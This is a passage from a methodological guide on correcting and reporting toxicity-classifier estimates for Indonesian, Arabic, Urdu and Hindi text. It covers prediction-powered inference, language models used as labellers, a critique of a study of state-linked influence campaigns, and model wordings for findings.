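For example, a model may predict 0.2 for each comment in a group where 40% are toxic, and people may have labelled a quarter of the group. Each labelled comment gets a value of 3.4 if toxic and −0.6 if harmless, which averages 1.0. The other three quarters get 0.2. The group average is 0.25 × 1.0 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.4, which is the true rate even though the model predicted 0.2. The method needs only accurate human labels and a known, nonzero chance of being selected for every comment, which sampling by score band provides.

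Machine labels help more when they are more accurate. Egami and colleagues tested the method on 500 texts labelled for toxicity, using an old language model that was right 57% of the time. The machine labels alone gave an estimate of the share of toxic texts that was off by 35 percentage points. The method removed this bias, but its typical error of 4.9 points was hardly better than the 5.0 points from 100 hand labels alone. On a misinformation task, where the model was right 78% of the time, the method reduced the typical error from 5.0 to 4.3 points.

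### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, offer a method that is simple enough to do by hand. For a share or an average, the estimate is

(mean machine label in the large collection) + (mean of *human label* − *machine label* in the hand-labelled sample).

In the first case for B, the classifier flags 7.25% of the large collection. In a typical random sample of 2,000 hand-labelled comments, it flags 145, while people label 100 as toxic. The mean difference, human labels minus classifier flags, is −45 / 2,000, or −2.25 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 5%. The sample and the large collection must come from the same population, so a sample of Indonesian tweets can't correct a figure for Indonesian YouTube comments.

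If the machine labels are poor, this estimate can be less precise than one from the hand labels alone. To prevent this, *PPI++* (2023) weights the machine labels by a number between 0 and 1, chosen from the data. The table compares the methods for the first pair of error rates, with 2,000 random hand-labelled comments and 100,000 others in each language. The margins come from variance formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

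| Method | 95% margin in A | 95% margin in B |
|---|---|---|
| Hand labels alone | ±0.96 points | ±0.96 points |
| Rogan and Gladen's formula | ±0.94 points | ±2.37 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±0.76 points | ±1.19 points |
| The same with the best weight | ±0.67 points | ±0.89 points |

In B, the estimate from Rogan and Gladen's formula is more than twice as uncertain as one that ignores the classifier. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than this formula in large samples. The formula is still useful when the share of toxic content has changed since the labelling but the classifier's error rates have not.

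The best weight is about 0.65 for language A and 0.31 for language B. Even with these weights, the estimated difference between the two languages has a margin of error of 1.1 percentage points, so 2,000 labels per language are too few to reliably distinguish 5% from 5.5%.

### Language models as labellers

Many researchers now ask a language model to label their texts. The results are still machine labels, with errors that can differ by language.

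In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often such errors lead to false findings. They had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from published social science research, used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, and compared the conclusions with those from human labels. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, and the smallest for about 50%. A researcher who chose among models and instruction wordings could have produced a significant result for 94% of the hypotheses with no true effect.

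These rates partly reflect the test, which counts a conclusion as wrong if a result moves from just below the significance threshold to just above it. Errors were most common near that threshold, but they also occurred far from it. The newest models tested, such as GPT-4o and Qwen3, are now old, and current ones probably do better. But on some tasks, even accurate models, with an F1 above 0.93, led to wrong conclusions more than half the time.

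Baumann and colleagues also tested remedies. With 100 human labels alone, about 10% of the hypotheses without a true effect produced a false positive, compared with 30 to 40% when they mixed human and machine labels without correction. Design-based supervised learning and a similar method also reduced false positives, but the share of real effects they missed was up to 60 percentage points higher than with the uncorrected mixture. On average, 1,000 human labels alone performed better than every method that used machine labels. In large samples, the weighted correction should in theory be at least as precise as the hand labels alone. The results seem to conflict with this, but a few hundred labels may be too few to estimate the correction well.

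Different models also err in different directions. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) warns that a lenient model can make a platform look safer than it is, and that switching models during a project can reverse a finding. Researchers who compare languages should therefore use the same model version and instructions throughout, and check the model's labels against human labels in each language. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists software packages for the correction.

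### Two objections to hand-labelled samples

Toxicity is partly a matter of opinion, so the corrected estimate depends on the judgement of the few people who label the sample. If they are too strict, the estimate will be too high, however large the sample. Chew and Williams accept this and define the true label as the one a text would receive under a stated procedure.

But the objection applies at least as much to the uncorrected score, because the classifier was also trained on people's votes, and in Perspective's case nobody outside Jigsaw knows whose. With a hand-labelled sample, researchers can describe the labellers and repeat the calculation with different ones. If Egyptian labellers put the toxic share of the same Arabic comments at 4% and Moroccan labellers at 7%, both figures belong in the paper, because they show a difference in the labellers' standards that a single toxicity score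 would hide.

The other objection is that once researchers have paid for a hand-labelled sample, they hardly need the classifier. This is often true for a single percentage. Wu and Resnick say that a classifier is of limited use for a single estimate, and TeBlunthuis and colleagues advise trying hand labels alone first. In the example above, to match the precision of 2,000 hand labels, researchers using the classifier would still need about 970 labels in A and 1,720 in B, so the classifier saves the least work in the languages it handles badly.

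A classifier saves more hand-labelling when toxicity is rare, because its scores help researchers find toxic comments to label. It also saves more when a study needs many estimates. Wu and Resnick used 3,460 labelled comments to estimate toxicity on three platforms in each of 52 weeks. With hand labels alone, they would have had about 22 comments for each platform and week.

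## How to word findings about Indonesian, Arabic, Urdu and Hindi content

Many researchers will have classifier scores but no hand-labelled sample. Whether the scores can still support a claim depends on how accurate a classifier the claim requires. Deciding which Indonesian comments to read first requires a much less accurate classifier than showing that Indonesians are more polite than Hindi speakers.

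| Claim | What has to be true | Without a hand-labelled sample |
|---|---|---|
| Within one language, posts with higher scores tend to be more toxic | The classifier ranks posts in that language much better than chance | Holds if someone has tested the classifier on similar text in that language |
| Toxicity rose or fell within one language | Sensitivity and specificity stayed the same | The direction holds if one model version scored everything and the mix of texts was stable, but the size of the change does not |
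| Within one language, toxicity goes with another variable, such as topic | Among equally toxic posts, errors do not depend on that variable | A hypothesis at best, unless there is other evidence about the errors |
| One language has more toxic posts than another | Error rates are equal, and "toxic" means the same in both languages | Does not hold, unless the gap is too large for any plausible error rates to explain |
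| A certain share of posts is toxic | The researcher knows the error rates | Does not hold |

The first claim applies only to averages. When a harmless Indonesian comment is paired with a toxic one, Perspective gives the harmless comment the higher toxicity score in nearly a fifth of pairs, so a researcher can't conclude from a higher score that one particular comment is more toxic than another.

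The third claim is risky because a classifier's errors may depend on a video's topic. If it tends to flag harmless comments that mention Islam, videos about religion will seem to attract more abuse than they do. TeBlunthuis and colleagues recommend using hand labels to test whether errors depend on the other variables in the analysis before choosing a correction.

Claims such as "toxicity rose faster in Hindi than in Arabic" belong in the fourth row, because they also compare languages. Some evidence suggests that scores can be consistent within a language but not comparable across languages. *Lost in Translation* found that rewording a bias-test item within Hindi changed its score far less than translating it from English into Hindi did.

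Survey researchers don't treat a gap between telephone and web answers as real until they have shown that both methods measure the same thing. Ikram and Haig (2026), in *Is the Platform Part of the Measurement?*, apply this rule to sentiment scores from different platforms. In their simulation, the unadjusted average score was positive when opinion was negative, or the reverse, on nearly a quarter of days. Adjusting for how each platform distorted the scores reduced this to fewer than one day in sixty, but they used the true distortions, which researchers would have to estimate in practice.

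Error rates can also be similar. Ikram and Haig cite a study of 120 people's Facebook posts and text messages, in which six of eight language models showed no significant difference in accuracy between posts and messages. With so few people, the study could have missed a difference, but the result is a reason to test for unequal errors instead of assuming them.

An easy but partial remedy is to set a baseline for each language from the classifier's scores on harmless sentences. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a machine translation study, does this. The baseline removes a constant shift in the scores, but it can't show whether the classifier misses more abuse in one language than in another, because the sentences contain no abuse.

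### A study of state-linked accounts

In *Toxicity in State Sponsored Information Operations*, Shafin and Ahmed (2025) studied 56 million posts from 42,405 accounts that Twitter had linked to influence campaigns from 18 countries and regions. They counted a post as toxic if any of six Perspective scores exceeded 0.5. By that count, 5.28% of posts from Russian campaigns were toxic, compared with 0.87% from Indonesian campaigns and 0.35% from Saudi ones. They interpret the low rates as suggesting "a preference for less aggressive communication strategies".

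This claim is about both a difference between languages and motives. Two annotators checked Perspective by labelling 500 posts, half of them flagged. One agreed with it on about 90% of the posts and the other on about 93%. All 500 were in English, so the check provides no evidence about Indonesian or Arabic.

The overall agreement that Shafin and Ahmed report is weak evidence even for English. Suppose Perspective flagged 1.5% of the English posts, as it did in the whole dataset, and was wrong about a tenth of the sample. If mistakes were equally common among flagged and unflagged posts, a tenth of all unflagged posts would be toxic, and the true toxic share would be about 11%. If all the mistakes were among the flagged posts, the true share would be about 1.2%. Shafin and Ahmed don't report agreement separately for flagged and unflagged posts, so readers can't tell which estimate is closer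 to the truth.

A tipping-point analysis would have shown how fragile the country comparison is. In this method, the researcher tries many combinations of error rates to find those that would overturn the conclusion (Gerlach-Wood, Tilling and colleagues, 2025, *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research*).

We can roughly estimate how many of the Indonesian accounts' posts were toxic by assuming that they wrote only in Indonesian, and that toxic and harmless scores form the bell curves assumed earlier, with Jigsaw's published AUC for Indonesian. Perspective flagged 0.87% of their posts. If it flagged 0.8% of harmless posts, it would catch about 13% of toxic ones, and 0.6% of all the posts would be toxic. If it flagged 0.5% of harmless posts, it would catch about 10% of toxic ones, and 4% of all the posts would be toxic. The Indonesian campaigns may therefore have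 been very mild, or nearly as toxic as the Russian ones appear to be.

The study's table also groups posts by country, not language, and Indonesian accounts may have posted partly in English. Shafin and Ahmed excluded posts in languages that Perspective doesn't support, such as Persian and Bangla, without saying how many. The 2.38% for Iran therefore leaves out any toxic posts in Persian, and may mostly describe what Iranian accounts wrote for foreigners.

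Their finding that toxic posts are more popular has a similar problem. Toxic posts received an average of 20.63 likes, reposts and replies, about six times the 3.46 for other posts. But Russian campaigns, whose posts were unusually popular, wrote a fifth of the toxic posts and only 6% of all posts. Without the Russian campaigns, the published averages imply about 3.7 reactions per toxic post and 2.0 per other post, which is less than double.

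A supportable wording of the country comparison is: "At least one of six Perspective scores exceeded 0.5 for 5.28% of the scored posts from Russian campaigns and 0.87% of those from Indonesian campaigns. Annotators checked only English posts, so the difference may come from the classifier."

### Why "performance may vary by language" is not enough

Shafin and Ahmed acknowledge the problem. They cite Nogara and colleagues' finding that Perspective scores German too high, warn that such bias could skew comparisons between countries, and ask for more validation in other languages. But their conclusion still treats the differences between countries as evidence of strategy. The German finding also doesn't show whether Indonesian or Arabic scores are too low.

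The sentence "performance may vary by language" is true of every classifier and compatible with every result. If a study reports more toxicity in Hindi than in Arabic, readers can't tell from that sentence whether the real difference is larger, smaller or reversed. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects*, a guide to epidemiological studies, recommends stating the type and direction of a bias and, if possible, its size.

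In the invented opening example, 9% of Hindi comments and 4% of Arabic comments scored above 0.7. A useful warning would be: "If the classifier wrongly flags about five more of every hundred harmless comments in Hindi than in Arabic, that alone would explain the gap." Readers can compare that difference with what they know about the classifier's errors.

Medical researchers also often mention measurement error without investigating or correcting it. Gerlach-Wood and colleagues cite a review of 565 medical studies, of which 44% mentioned measurement error. Only 7% of those, about 17 studies, investigated or corrected it. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* (2025) argues that researchers should build corrections into the analysis instead of only acknowledging the error. TeBlunthuis and colleagues use the term "transparency ritual"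 for reporting accuracy figures without a correction.

A warning qualifies a finding only if it changes the wording of the finding itself, including in the abstract. *Online and Survey Representations of Well-Being* at least identifies its country rankings as the claim at risk, but it doesn't indicate how much those rankings might change.

### Sentences for each language

All figures in the model sentences below are invented.

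**Indonesian.** The sentence "Only 4% of Indonesian comments are toxic, according to Perspective, which supports Indonesian" claims too much. Support means only that the service accepts the language, and Indonesian had the lowest published AUC. Without hand labels, the researcher can write: "Perspective scored 4% of the Indonesian comments above 0.7. Its error rates on these comments are unknown, so this is not an estimate of how many are toxic." With hand labels, the researcher can estimate how many are toxic: "Three Indonesian speakers, two of whom also speak Javanese, labelled a random sample of 2,300 comments. We estimate that 7% of all the comments are toxic (95% interval: 6% to 8%)."

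**Arabic.** "Arabic comments became more toxic after the election" combines dialects that may have different error rates. Perspective API's documentation lists only "Arabic", so researchers can't use it to compare dialects. A better wording is: "Among comments that Egyptian annotators identified as Egyptian Arabic, the share scoring above 0.7 rose from 3% to 5%. We scored all of them in the same week." Readers then know the dialect and who identified it, and a change of model version is unlikely to explain the rise. A news channel's country is a poor guide to dialect, because Moroccans also comment on Egyptian videos. If nobody has identified the dialects, the researcher should say that they are unknown and avoid conclusions about "Arabic speakers".

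**Urdu.** Perspective doesn't support Urdu, so "Perspective shows that Urdu comments are less toxic than Hindi ones" misstates what it scored. A researcher who scored translations could write: "We translated the Urdu comments into English with Google Translate, and Perspective gave 4% of the translations a toxicity score above 0.7. We scored the Hindi comments without translating them, so the Urdu and Hindi results are not comparable."

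Translating the Hindi comments too would make the procedure the same, but the translation software might still lose more insults in one language than in the other. Omnilingual MT found that current translation systems rarely add toxicity, but it tested them on harmless sentences, so the result can't show how often they remove it. Researchers studying a language that the classifier supports can avoid the problem by scoring the original text. *Ideological discrepancy between Facebook pages and shared news* (2026) did this with Portuguese posts because translation can lower their scores.

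If the researcher instead declares Urdu in Latin letters as Hinglish, or uses a model with no labelled Urdu examples, they should say so when reporting the result: "A model trained on Hinglish flagged 4% of the Urdu comments in Latin letters." This figure describes the model's output, and becomes evidence about toxicity only after Urdu speakers have labelled some of the comments.

**Hindi.** The statement "9% of Hindi comments are toxic" combines results for two scripts. Jigsaw published a high AUC for Hinglish, which is written in Latin letters, but none for Hindi in Devanagari. The researcher should report the two separately: "Perspective scored 6% of the 4,000 comments in Devanagari and 11% of the 6,000 Hinglish comments above 0.7." The combined figure is still 9%, but readers can see that it depends on the share of Hinglish. If that share rose from 60% to 80% the next year and nothing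 else changed, the combined figure would rise to 10%. The researcher also shouldn't conclude that people who write in Hinglish are ruder, because error rates may differ between the scripts.

Findings from emotion classifiers need the same care. "Urdu speakers are angry about the budget" should become "An XLM-R classifier labelled 30% of the Urdu comments as angry, but no Urdu speaker has checked the labels." Even accurate labels would show only how angry the comments seem to readers.

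### What to report

A reader needs six things to judge a finding about one of these languages:

- **Tool, version and query date.** For Perspective, the query date has to stand in for a version number. For a language model, the exact instructions are also necessary.
- **Language identification.** Researchers should say whether people or software identified the language, script and dialect, and which language they declared to the classifier.
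- **Threshold.** This includes the reason for choosing it and the results at one or two others. If several scores count, as in Shafin and Ahmed's rule, the paper should give the result for each.
- **Error rates for each language, with intervals.** Sensitivity and specificity should come from text like the text in the study, with the number of labels and a description of the labellers.
- **Excluded texts.** The paper should give the number for each language and the reason, such as an unsupported language or a failed request.
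- **Sensitivity of the result to plausible error rates.** If there are no hand labels, the paper should say which error rates would reverse the conclusion. If there are, TeBlunthuis and colleagues advise publishing both the corrected and the uncorrected estimate.

Gerlach-Wood and colleagues found 17 software tools for this kind of sensitivity analysis, though few handle misclassified categories. A spreadsheet is enough for a simple percentage.

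### Perspective scores after the closure

Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access in February 2026, so only researchers who already have access can rescore their texts before the service ends. They should save the text, all the scores, the declared language and the date of each query.

Researchers can still correct the old scores with a hand-labelled sample if the texts survive. Otherwise, they should report the finding in the past tense with its date: "In March 2023, Perspective scored 4% of these comments above 0.7." They shouldn't extend the old series with scores from a new classifier, because the change of tool could itself cause a jump.

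Hartmann and colleagues released an archive that can help with some of these problems. They submitted 6,162,826 records from 77 datasets to Perspective and obtained scores for 5,897,618. The archive gives six scores for each text, the time of the query, and the language that Perspective detected. It doesn't contain the texts, which researchers have to get from the original datasets.

A researcher who scored the archived Indonesian collection in 2022 can compare those scores with the 2026 scores to see how much Perspective's scoring of that collection changed. Researchers can also run a new classifier on the archived Arabic texts and compare its scores with Perspective's. Converting new scores to Perspective's scale would keep them comparable with older scores but would also carry over Perspective's errors. Hartmann and colleagues recommend using the archive only as a fixed reference for historical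 comparison, and using human labels for new evaluations where possible.

The archive could also fill a gap in the evidence because it includes 501,348 records from *HateDay*. A researcher could match that study's human labels to the archived toxicity scores to estimate the score's sensitivity and specificity on Arabic and Indonesian tweets, without retrieving the texts from X. The archive has about twice as many *HateDay* records as the study's original sample, so the researcher would first have to establish which of them came from random sampling.

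The 77 datasets offer less for Urdu and Hindi than for Indonesian and Arabic. None is listed as Urdu, and the only one listed as Hindi is a functional test with 5,884 records. Neither that test nor the multilingual collection for India can supply error rates for ordinary Hindi comments.
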